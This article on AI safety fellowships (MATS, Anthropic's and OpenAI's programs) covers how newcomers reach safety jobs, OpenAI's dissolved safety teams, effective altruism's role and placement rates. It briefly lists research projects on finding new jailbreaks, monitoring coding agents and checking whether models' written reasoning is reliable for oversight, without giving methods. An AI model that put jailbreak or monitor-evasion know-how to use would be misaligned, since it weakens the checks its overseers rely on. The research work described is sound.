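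OpenAI has not announced how many fellows it accepted or who they are. By early December 2026, a fellow who had started on time would have been a little over halfway through the program. Useful hiring figures are unlikely before mid-2027, since Kidd estimates that hiring at frontier labs takes three to six months. Even then, the first cohort, like Anthropic's, may be too small to be a good guide to later ones.

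It is also unclear whether OpenAI intends to hire its fellows. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions developing talent but not jobs at the company, whereas Anthropic hinted at jobs when it launched its own fellowship. Over five months, OpenAI's mentors will get to know the fellows well, so some job offers would be natural even if OpenAI didn't plan to make any.

### The New Yorker investigation

OpenAI's critics saw the Fellowship as a poor replacement for safety work that the company had abandoned. The New Yorker article on OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, came out a few hours before the announcement. According to The Next Web, they wrote about the dissolved teams and also reported that the company had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its US tax filings. When they asked to interview researchers working on existential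 safety, an OpenAI representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing."

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the superalignment team. The New Yorker article also reported that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

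The Next Web concluded that the Fellowship kept safety research "at arm's length" from the company instead of rebuilding its internal safety teams. This is a fair description, since fellows have no access to internal systems. But OpenAI never said the fellows would do the work of its own teams. The program could succeed at supporting independent research and training people even if the critics are right about the rest of the company.

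For a newcomer who wants a job, it matters more whether OpenAI will have positions for its successful fellows. That depends on its safety teams, which the company has reorganized several times.

### How the lost teams affect newcomers

The Next Web lists three teams that OpenAI dissolved between May 2024 and February 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a larger reorganization in July 2026, the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a disputed Financial Times report that the company had also broken up the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks.

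| Date | What happened | What became of the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team | Wider research teams absorbed it |
| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, left | Not stated |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months | Not stated |
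| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke's departure as head of safety systems became public | Safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, Vice President of Research and Safety; Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems |
| End of July 2026 | The Preparedness team disbanded, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Senior staff in existing teams lead the work on biological and cyber risks |

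People don't necessarily lose their jobs when a lab dissolves their team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job in the Preparedness changes. OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that separate leaders now handle the different risks, and disagree mainly about whether this still counts as a team. After OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, Fortune (2024) reported that the company would fold it into broader research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, said some Superalignment members moved to teams where they could continue similar work.

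But Kokotajlo also estimated, in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the safety of future, much more capable systems remained by August 2024. The departures included John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. The estimate comes from one former employee, who was a strong critic of the company, and it leaves out people who worked on the safety of current models. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, but Goldman quotes no alternative figure from the company.

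If the count is even roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of the people who could have supervised newcomers in this area. Experienced researchers can work on a team that is short of senior staff, but a newcomer needs somebody's time every week. Hehir said some teams at OpenAI had no capacity to take anyone, whether a resident or a permanent employee. Teams that have just lost their leaders are presumably more likely to lack that capacity.

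A fellow may also lose the one person who could recommend them from inside the company. Kokotajlo mentored in the first round of the Astra Fellowship, which ended in spring 2024, and left OpenAI within weeks. His fellows could still use him as a reference, but he could no longer argue for them in OpenAI's hiring decisions.

The same problem may have affected MATS. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers Over 'Breach Of Trust'* (Pandey, 2026) names them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute.

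Korbak was one of the 18 possible mentors in the OpenAI stream. He also shared a smaller stream on monitoring AI agents with Micah Carroll, another OpenAI researcher, according to MATS's *Tomek Korbak, Micah Carroll*. Losing one mentor matters little to a group of 18 but halves a two-mentor stream's link to the company, which is a good practical reason for labs to use large shared streams. It may hurt a fellow's prospects elsewhere less, since Korbak had also worked at Anthropic and been a visiting researcher with Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, who both mentor there now.

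His dismissal could also discourage applicants. People who want to work on safety because they worry about what labs might do will notice when a lab fires safety researchers, even if it had good reasons. Some will presumably prefer Anthropic, Google DeepMind or a nonprofit.

OpenAI still recruits for safety. Around June 2026, shortly before the July reorganization, it was advertising research jobs on at least two alignment teams. The first, according to OpenAI's job listing *Researcher, Alignment Science*, studies how to make models follow a user's intent and report honestly on what they have done. The second, described in *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, builds systems that supervise AI agents, including tools that review code and monitor the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both teams combine research with work on deployed models.

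The 18 possible mentors in MATS are another sign that OpenAI still has room for newcomers. But they are too different from the 16 people Kokotajlo counted in 2024 for a comparison to show that OpenAI has replaced the staff it lost. The 18 include a program manager and someone who detects attacks on the company's computers, and MATS calls its list tentative.

The kind of work available has probably changed more than the number of places. Most projects in the MATS stream concern systems that exist now or will soon. They include building an evaluator that decides whether to give a coding agent the extra permissions it requests, finding new jailbreaks, and testing whether a model's written reasoning is reliable enough for monitoring. The stream also includes a few conceptual questions, such as how AI might concentrate power. A good engineer who wants to build such safeguards may have a better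 chance at OpenAI than in 2024, but someone who hoped to join a team devoted to controlling superintelligence would have to look harder for a place.

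## How people reach the fellowships, and the part played by effective altruism

Gabriel Wu, one of the 18 OpenAI employees who may mentor in MATS, does not seem to have done MATS, Astra or a lab fellowship himself. When he started at Harvard, someone gave him a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about risks that could end civilization. Harvard had no formal AI safety group yet, so Wu joined seven to ten people who met every week in a dining hall to talk about such risks. He later attended a long workshop in Orinda, near Berkeley. The following winter he did REMIX, the month of interpretability research, where he met the people around Constellation. He then applied for an internship at Redwood for the next summer.

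When the older students graduated, Wu became director of the group, by then called the Harvard AI Safety Student Team. He also worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, on estimating how often a language model will produce an output too rare to find by sampling. Wu lists the resulting paper, written with Jacob Hilton, as a spotlight at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. He applied to several labs, and several people persuaded him to choose OpenAI, where he now does alignment research, according to MATS.

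By then Wu had a strong record that any lab could check, so it is hard to say how much the dining-hall group contributed. He thinks it contributed a lot. The older students kept reminding him to apply for things, and he thinks he would have been less likely to do REMIX without those reminders.

Wu's story is one of several that Asya Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker, published to encourage people to work on capacity-building. Claude drafted the summaries and she edited them. She says she cherry-picked the stories to some extent, so they illustrate how the early steps can fit together but are weaker evidence of how often this happens.

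### What people do before a fellowship

University groups mostly run discussions and tell their members about opportunities. 80,000 Hours thinks these groups can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, but easily fall apart without strong organisers. Kairos, which helps students run these groups, has had trouble keeping organisers. Most participants in its program for organisers have gone into research instead.

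A reading course teaches the main arguments about AI risk and the main technical ideas for reducing it, usually through weekly reading and an online discussion. The best known is AI Safety Fundamentals, which an effective altruism group in Cambridge started and BlueDot Impact now runs. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports in a guide that nearly 1,000 of them now work full time on AI safety. That number is surprisingly high, since 80,000 Hours estimates in the same guide that the entire field had just over a thousand people in 2025. Kidd has estimated the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, in which case BlueDot's share would be between a quarter and a half. BlueDot and 80,000 Hours may also define an AI safety job differently.

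80,000 Hours calculates that BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers if its courses made each of those 1,000 people only about 10% more likely to join the field. The 10% is an assumption, and many people who sign up for an AI safety course are presumably already thinking about working in the field.

MATS used to expect this sort of knowledge. For the winter 2023–24 round, it described its ideal applicant as someone who knew as much about the field as a graduate of the basic course, although it encouraged others to apply too. In the previous round, it taught its fellows a more advanced course, Alignment 201. Rocket and colleagues found that about a quarter of the fellows attended none of the four discussions and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had assigned their own reading, and some told fellows to give the course low priority.

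Bootcamps teach practical skills. Redwood's MLAB taught people to build and train machine-learning models, and REMIX taught them to investigate how a model works inside. ARENA, a several-week bootcamp in London, covers both, along with reinforcement learning and evaluations. These programs also introduce people to employers. Max Nadeau, then a student at Harvard, got an offer to help teach MLAB and had three weeks to learn the material. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood, and he now makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving.

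People who cannot move to Berkeley or London can do mentored research part time. SPAR matches them with mentors online, pays no stipend, and took about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Participants learn to carry out a research project with somebody more experienced. Kidd would bet that their research has much less impact on average than that of MATS fellows, but he recommends the program to people who live elsewhere. He told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that remote programs cannot reproduce the contacts people make in person. Even if he met all 300 participants, they would make far fewer connections than if they came to the Bay Area and met a thousand other people.

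AI Safety Camp also runs part-time projects in which teams of newcomers learn research by doing it together. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* is a post about the camp's uncertain future. In the comments, a participant from spring 2022 said that the camp is designed to work without established mentors, who are scarce, and that MATS could not have replaced it for them. Another commenter was more sceptical and saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down.

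### How often one fellowship leads to another

Christopher Clay, who was studying where fellows end up, tested part of the assumption that people take these steps in order, from a course to SPAR to MATS to a lab. He went through 647 profiles of current and former fellows by hand, from nine programs that he thought could lead directly to a job, and recorded which other fellowships each person had done. The table shows the five largest groups. GovAI and Talos focus on AI policy, while ERA and Pivotal support both technical and policy research.

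| Program | Profiles | Did a fellowship before | Did a fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Across the nine programs, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one before and 72 had done one after, so only 13 had done both, which suggests that few people do a long series of fellowships.

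MATS had the most people in common with SPAR (13), AI Safety Camp (nine) and ARENA (seven). Clay counted moves in both directions, though presumably most people did MATS second. Even if these were 29 different people who all did MATS second, the three programs would have supplied only 13% of the 218 MATS fellows in his data. Clay concluded that fellowships mostly take people from outside the usual sequence of programs.

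This is true of fellowships, but it doesn't mean most fellows were new to AI safety. Clay did not count university groups or reading courses as fellowships, and people may leave a part-time program off their profile. Adam Kaufman, the student who met Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, had already joined a reading group run by Harvard's safety team and made most of his close friends there. Bergal's account suggests that Clay would have recorded no fellowship for him before MATS, yet Kaufman thinks the Harvard group probably made him seriously consider the work.

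Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. One reader replied that some people need six months to change careers instead of three, which seems reasonable. MATS gives most of its fellows extra months through its own extension, which may be why so few of them go on to another program. The overall share who do another fellowship will also rise somewhat, because Clay included people who were still in their fellowships.

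Many people apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. They did better than first-time applicants, mainly because a larger share passed the early stages. It is unclear whether they had improved since last applying or whether the people who had come closest to getting in were the most likely to try again.

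### Coefficient Giving's survey

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI labs and nonprofits and promising people early in their careers. It asked them an open-ended question about the four most important influences on their current path. According to Bergal, 60% named at least one program or organisation that her team was funding.

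| Influence among the top four | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The low figure for MATS is weaker evidence against the program than it seems, because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and had few alumni. People asked about their whole career also tend to remember what first got them interested, which usually happened before any fellowship. The survey is therefore much better evidence about how people entered the field than about how they got a job at Anthropic.

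An obvious weakness of the survey is that Coefficient Giving, the funder, both ran it and chose the respondents. Some of them came through the organisations it wanted to assess. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought Coefficient Giving's grantees to mind. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says her team tries to correct for them when it uses the results. The survey also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many people attended the same student groups but went into unrelated careers.

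Coefficient Giving also funds so much of the field that anyone influenced by an organised program was quite likely to name one of its grantees. The 60% partly reflects how widely it gives. I put more weight on the 25% for university groups, because a student who names friends from a weekly meeting is describing a fairly specific experience. But even that figure is old, and Bergal thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, while people now more often encounter AI safety directly.

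### Money from effective altruists

Commentators sometimes call fellows "EA-adjacent". This can mean that donors close to effective altruism fund their fellowships, that they heard about the program through the movement, or that they share its beliefs. A fellow may fit one description but not the others.

Effective altruism's clearest role is in funding. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in the movement, pays for most of MATS, so most MATS fellows depend on its money, whatever they think of effective altruism. Fellows in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own programs are supported by those labs instead.

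The money may have influenced the research more than it influenced the choice of fellows. Kidd told Haimes that in MATS's early days he tried hard to understand and reproduce how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its decisions. MATS set up a mentor selection committee of the experts the funder would have consulted anyway. Haimes suggested this was a warning sign that MATS might be choosing mentors to please its donor. Kidd denied it. He said MATS had discussed research topics with Coefficient Giving more in the early days, but for at least two and a half years had chosen mentors without consulting it. He thought some other donors were pickier about the research they supported.

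Kidd may well be right that nobody at Coefficient Giving approves the list. But a committee modelled on the funder's advisers will often make the decisions the funder would have made, and the mentors then choose the fellows. Effective altruism can strongly influence a fellowship indirectly in this way, even if most of the applicants have never been to one of the movement's meetings.

### Where the applicants come from

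The first MATS participants came from a course run by the Cambridge effective altruism group. Kidd organised the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021.

By the summer 2023 round, MATS was advertising more widely. It posted on Twitter and got a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. MATS expected these ads to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but had not yet seen many applicants come from them. It was also targeting AI safety student groups, which were growing quickly. It relied on the existing AI safety community to reach senior researchers, but admitted that this didn't seem to be working.

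There seem to be no public figures on how applicants hear about MATS, so the evidence is indirect. Completed applications rose from 1,184 in summer 2024 to about 2,200 in summer 2026. According to MATS, the share of applicants with a doctoral education also rose in every round from summer 2024 to winter 2026, from 20% to 28%. This suggests that the program was becoming better known in ordinary academia. About a quarter of applicants are unclassified in the summer 2026 figures, so it is unclear whether the trend continued.

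Applicants' referees are more informative. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 (11%) had a referee at an AI safety organisation. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of these applicants and 7.2% of the others, so knowing someone in the field was associated with much better odds. But 140 of the 189 people mentors ranked had no such referee. Academic referees in AI or machine learning were considerably more common, and 87 of the 189 had one.

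These numbers are somewhat uncertain because an AI system sorted the referees and may have put some safety researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI under industry. Referees from safety organisations are also not necessarily effective altruists. Still, the mix of referees makes it unlikely that MATS in 2026 was choosing mainly from a small circle of people who already knew each other.

Notices about MATS and the labs' own programs now also go well beyond effective altruism's usual channels, to engineering students, legal academics and a mailing list for discrete mathematics researchers. But many people who see these notices never get in, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how its fellows first heard of the program.

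### What the fellows believe

MATS cares what its applicants believe about AI. In summer 2026 it asked them to put a list of AI risks in order and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants with scores in the top fifth and 3.8% of those with scores in the bottom fifth. Much of the difference was because low scorers were less likely to reach the last stage, where mentors made their choices.

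Experience in the field mattered much less. MATS counted how many kinds of AI safety activity each applicant had listed, such as courses and research programs. This count was barely better than guessing at predicting whom mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.525. Length of involvement did slightly better, at about 0.60, and the score for ordering the risks did best, at about 0.65. An applicant who had thought carefully about AI risk on their own could therefore do well without having attended many AI safety programs or events. But the score may partly measure whether applicants know the expected answer. Anyone who has read a few of the field's essays could probably guess much of it.

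One person who attended MATS in the summers of 2023 and 2025 met a few people in the later round who had apparently never thought much about whether AI could threaten human survival, but most of the others were very worried about it. In an informal poll, a significant minority had preordered Yudkowsky's book on the subject. This account is much more favorable than that of the critic who told Kidd that half of the fellows couldn't explain the risk.

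Another commenter suggested that the proportion of long-standing enthusiasts might have fallen because they applied to the early rounds, and MATS then grew faster than the supply of people like them. If that is right, the change could have happened without MATS deliberately looking for a different sort of person.

People can also worry about AI without being effective altruists. Somebody can read Yudkowsky, conclude that advanced AI might kill everyone, and apply to MATS without ever comparing AI with malaria or factory farming. Concern about AI and effective altruism were harder to separate for people who entered the field earlier. Nanda, for example, came across effective altruism and LessWrong at 14 through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and later made friends in the Cambridge effective altruism group. He expected to go into finance until a call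 with 80,000 Hours helped persuade him to try AI safety. He then spent a year in three research internships, one of them at DeepMind, before Anthropic hired him.

A student like Nanda could now find AI safety through a machine learning course or a news story and apply directly to MATS. Public data suggest that this is increasingly common, but no public survey seems to record whether fellows consider themselves effective altruists. Kidd says he hopes AI safety will become "a much broader church".

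People in the field disagree about whether this would make for better researchers. The critic who argued with Kidd is very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't care deeply about existential risk. One MATS mentor thinks this concern is a poor criterion for choosing technical researchers and would rather have people who badly want to understand how intelligence works, though he thought few of the fellows' projects showed that desire either. Kidd has said that Anthropic struggles to find talented people who also share its mission, and that it wants them particularly for its safety teams.

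## Why safety teams hire people they have already supervised

An interview can give a lab some idea of whether an applicant cares about AI risk, and a coding test shows roughly how well they program. It is much harder to learn in a few hours how they would choose a research question or respond to three weeks of unproductive experiments. Someone who has supervised them for months has probably seen both. MATS and the lab fellowships would therefore be useful to hiring managers even if fellows learned nothing from them.

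Fellows learn a good deal, but MATS has openly said that it relies heavily on selection. yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, leaders, funders and others for MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024). They noted that useful research skills take years to develop and the research phase of MATS then lasted ten weeks, so it was more reliable to choose applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch.

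### Few supervisors and costly mistakes

A second MATS study gives the fullest explanation of why employers want this evidence. For the study, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last three months of 2025. Many had promising junior applicants and some had money to hire them, but they lacked senior people to supervise new hires. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well.

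Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI might have 10 to 20 people each, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. A team like this is shorter of management time than of money for salaries. According to Kidd, it mainly considers whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether they could soon take on some of it themselves.

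Under these conditions, a poor hire takes up time that a better researcher could have used. Michelle Hutchinson's *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (2025), which draws on over ten years of hiring in effective altruism organisations, says that a large company can cope with one mediocre employee, but a start-up with a mediocre early employee may fail. A safety team at a frontier lab is in between, since the company will survive but the team may lose months of work.

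Some employers seem to take this caution very far. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. Some of these professionals had come across organisations that openly preferred leaving a post empty to making a risky hire. One interviewee went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of these professionals wanted jobs in operations, policy or communications, so their experience is better evidence of attitudes in the field than of how labs hire researchers.

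The same interviews suggest that written applications are becoming less informative. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters described résumés that matched the job advertisement too closely to be authentic, and some applicants in one pool could not discuss the experience they had listed. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

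Employers therefore rely on what they or a trusted colleague have seen. MATS's interviewees gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. They had little use for ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Hutchinson finds a reference useful when she has worked with the referee, because she then knows roughly how good that person's judgment is and how freely they give praise. Her ideal referee has worked with both her and the applicant.

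A MATS mentor who works at Anthropic can tell a hiring manager there what a fellow was like to supervise. This helps explain why, according to Anthropic, most of its Alignment Science team's recent hires came through its own fellowship and similar programs.

One weakness of this way of hiring is that the people who know a candidate best also tend to like them, and a mentor may want to keep a fellow who is halfway through a useful project. Hutchinson suggests listening to such people but discounting what they say, which works only if the employer knows how much to discount. One experienced hiring manager who replied to her also worried about employers who ask for references without the candidate's knowledge, and now usually asks whether the candidate has agreed. A fellow supervised inside a lab has little control over this, because the mentor and the hiring manager may talk informally.

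### How a long trial changes the odds

An invented example illustrates how much difference a trial can make. Suppose 100 applicants all have strong applications, and 30 of them would do well in the job. The team can interview them, try them out for four weeks, or work with them for four months. The table gives the number of applicants who would get a strong result under each option.

| Evidence | Strong results among the 30 who would do well | Strong results among the 70 who would not | Chance that someone with a strong result would do well |
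|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 18 | 28 | 39% |
| Four-week trial | 21 | 14 | 60% |
| Four months of joint research | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Four months, with so much help that weaker people also look good | 24 | 21 | 53% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For four months of joint research, the calculation is:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 77%

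Before seeing any evidence, the team would have put the chance that a candidate is suitable at 30%. A good interview raises it by nine percentage points, because many unsuitable people also interview well. Four months of good work raises it by 47 points, mainly because few unsuitable people can appear suitable for that long.

If a poor hire does twice as much harm as a good hire does good, the team should hire only people whose chance of doing well is above two thirds. Even the best interview would not be enough, and the team would leave the post empty unless it could find someone it had already worked with for months. A lab can therefore reject many good people and still be acting sensibly.

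Critics in *New talent is coming to AI safety* argue that leaving a post empty also does harm. They find it odd that a field which expects dangerous AI soon takes large risks with grants but hardly any with staff. In the example, if an empty post loses half as much value as a good hire adds, the required chance of a good hire falls from two thirds to one half, and a strong four-week trial is enough. One commenter who had worked in regulated finance said that firms there accept the occasional bad hire as a normal part of business and worry more about slow hiring. The criticism is fair, although a bank presumably has more people available to supervise the replacement.

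Employers disagree on how long a trial should last. Some of MATS's interviewees said that three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. The last row of the table illustrates this problem. If the mentor supplies most of the ideas, the employer learns less from four months of good results than from a four-week trial in which the candidate worked alone.

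Others wanted four-week trials, which they thought would let them assess four or five times as many people. With the invented numbers, four such trials would produce an average of 0.84 suitable people with strong results, compared with 0.24 from one four-month project. They would also produce eight times as many false successes (0.56 compared with 0.07) and hardly any finished research. Short trials make sense if a lab mainly wants to find people, but a mentor who needs a paper by the end of the summer would probably choose the longer project.

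The interviewees also suggested that mentors fill in a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort and could help fellows whose mentor is not well known at the lab where they apply. It would be less useful if mentors rated nearly everyone highly, which is why academic references are so unhelpful.

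### Jobs that fellowships rarely lead to

Supervised research is good evidence of how well someone would do a research job, but labs also need people to put safety methods into products. They might have to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS's interviewees said that nobody can learn this work outside a frontier lab and it requires senior software engineering skills, which usually come from years in industry.

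Labs fill these jobs mostly with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems and whose work the labs have already watched. Fellows mostly work outside the labs' internal code, so some interviewees wanted fellowships to have large shared codebases where fellows could practise. Until fellowships offer this, fellows have a better chance in research, especially if they know a lot about something the lab needs, such as evaluating language models.

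A candidate with a good reference also needs an open post. Some of the larger organisations in the MATS study had people available to supervise newcomers but could not get approval to hire any.

Other surveys suggest that many employers, but not all, want people who can work independently. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers most wanted people who could lead work on their own from the start. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which covers 38 leaders of organisations in the field, several respondents said that talent or one to three years of relevant experience, together with a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough for some jobs. They excluded technical research, which is the work most MATS fellows hope to do at a lab.

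MATS and BlueDot both stand to benefit from these conclusions. Employers who want people with a trusted reference have a reason to recruit from MATS, and both MATS reports end by inviting donations. BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own course. The MATS reports also summarize anonymous conversations without counting how many people held each view. But the interviewees had no obvious reason to exaggerate their shortage of supervisors, and the labs' heavy use of mentored programs is consistent with what they said.

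### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The 2024 MATS study divided safety researchers into three types. Few people fit one type perfectly, and experienced researchers often combine them, but the names are now common in the field.

| Type | Main strength | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and uses each result to plan the next | First choice of frontier-lab safety teams and of small organisations | Still the strongest, but interviewees expected AI to take over much of the work |
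| Connector | Links theories of AI risk to experiments, and so opens new lines of research | Low, except for people with a record of very good ideas | Most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years |
| Amplifier | Knows enough to be useful in research, but is best at managing people and projects | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff, second choice of lab safety teams | Growing |

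In 2024 the labs particularly wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning, because the labs had a long list of experiments and too few people to run them. According to one of the study's authors, many interviewees asked for about 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Iterators were also easier to identify, because an employer could learn a lot about them from their papers, code and test scores. The most reliable way to recognise a Connector was for several experts to talk with the person over weeks.

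MATS found low demand for Connectors partly because it asked existing organisations, which one reader said is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Many Connectors start their own organisations and then hire Iterators. An applicant with an original research agenda may be very valuable to the field without being attractive to a lab that already has its own.

Another commenter, who appeared to work on Anthropic's interpretability team, disputed the labs' ranking. That team considered management its most important vacancy in April 2024, and it could not have done one of its main projects without research engineers. A member of the MATS team replied that one good manager makes it possible to hire five to ten more Iterators. A lab could therefore need a manager most urgently and still need more Iterators than managers. The reply also supports the later finding that supervision,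 rather than money or applicants, limits how fast teams can grow.

By late 2025 the labs still wanted Iterators, but increasingly ones with exceptional research taste or some of a Connector's originality. Teichman attributed this to an expectation that AI would take over the more routine parts of Iterators' work. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, but thought the direction had been right. MATS has strong evidence about what employers wanted when it interviewed them, but much weaker evidence that employers can predict what they will want in 2028.

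### AI and junior hiring

Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer junior people within two to five years for technical work that mostly consists of carrying out someone else's plan. Some teams at frontier labs already had AI agents that built entire features. Experienced engineers got more out of these agents because they noticed badly designed code, which junior engineers often accepted and somebody had to rewrite later.

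Kidd was somewhat more optimistic about young people in January 2026, because many of them had used the latest tools constantly and some companies had begun to allow AI in coding interviews. But he expected Amplifiers to become the most sought-after type within a year or two. He argued that as AI makes technical work easier, good management becomes the scarcer skill.

By late 2026 the change seemed to be arriving sooner than the interviewees had expected. METR reported that AI models' research abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Well-defined experiments with a clear measure of success, the kind a supervisor would once have given a new Iterator, will probably be among the first research tasks AI takes over.

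*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports that juniors fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site that summarised the study, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI.

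Despite these figures, Anthropic may be hiring as many juniors as before. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that the company tripled in size and still hires more technical staff than it used to. If it hired three times as many technical people in 2026 as in early 2025, 9% would be the same number of juniors as 27% was then. A company growing this fast also needs experienced people to manage new hires, so AI may not explain the whole change.

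Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its product can do the work of employees. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock-market listing. The figures cover technical departments as a whole, and safety teams may differ. Still, given the managers' answers, AI probably explains a good part of the fall.

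AI may also be making the shortage of supervisors worse. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Employees spent about 22% of their time managing agents, more than twice the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny. Hochstein notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. A senior researcher can now spend a spare hour supervising either a junior colleague or several agents, and the agents will often produce something sooner.

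Labs are still looking for newcomers, and USC Viterbi was advertising Anthropic's fellowship in September 2026. A fellowship lets a lab try out someone junior while committing to only a few months, so labs may rely on fellowships more as they advertise fewer junior jobs.

There are also more openings for Amplifiers, at least at MATS. In October it was recruiting research managers with two to five years' experience in management, research or mentoring (MATS, *Research Manager*, 2026). It planned to double its staff and fill more than 40 posts a year (MATS, *Recruiting Lead*, 2026). These jobs suit people partway through a career better than new graduates.

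Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. Some employers doubt that three months under a mentor can show these qualities, so fellows who still want a research job at a lab may learn more about their chances, and give the lab better evidence, by staying for an extension and leading their own project.

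## What the placement rates show and what they leave out

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full time to work on AI safety. These rates can't be used to compare how well the two programs place people in safety jobs, because MATS counts work anywhere in those fields while Anthropic counts only its own hires. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have found the same work without a fellowship.

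### The rates side by side

| Program and rate | Group covered | What counts as success | Date | Who reported it | Are frontier-lab safety jobs separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 78% | 72 survey respondents from the first four rounds | A job, internship or independent research in alignment | 2024 | MATS | No |
| MATS, 75% | Alumni from before 2026 | Work in AI alignment, transparency and security | September 2026 | MATS | No |
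| Neel Nanda's MATS fellows, 14% | About 50 people he had mentored | Interpretability research at a frontier lab | 2025 | Nanda | Yes, for one kind of safety work |
| Astra, over 80% | First cohort, about 20 people | A full-time AI safety role | Not stated | Constellation | No |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, over 35% | Past cohorts | A full-time safety job at Anthropic | October 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, for one lab |
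| OpenAI Residency, no rate | – | A full-time job at OpenAI in any field | – | – | No |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, no rate yet | First round ends in February 2027 | – | – | – | – |

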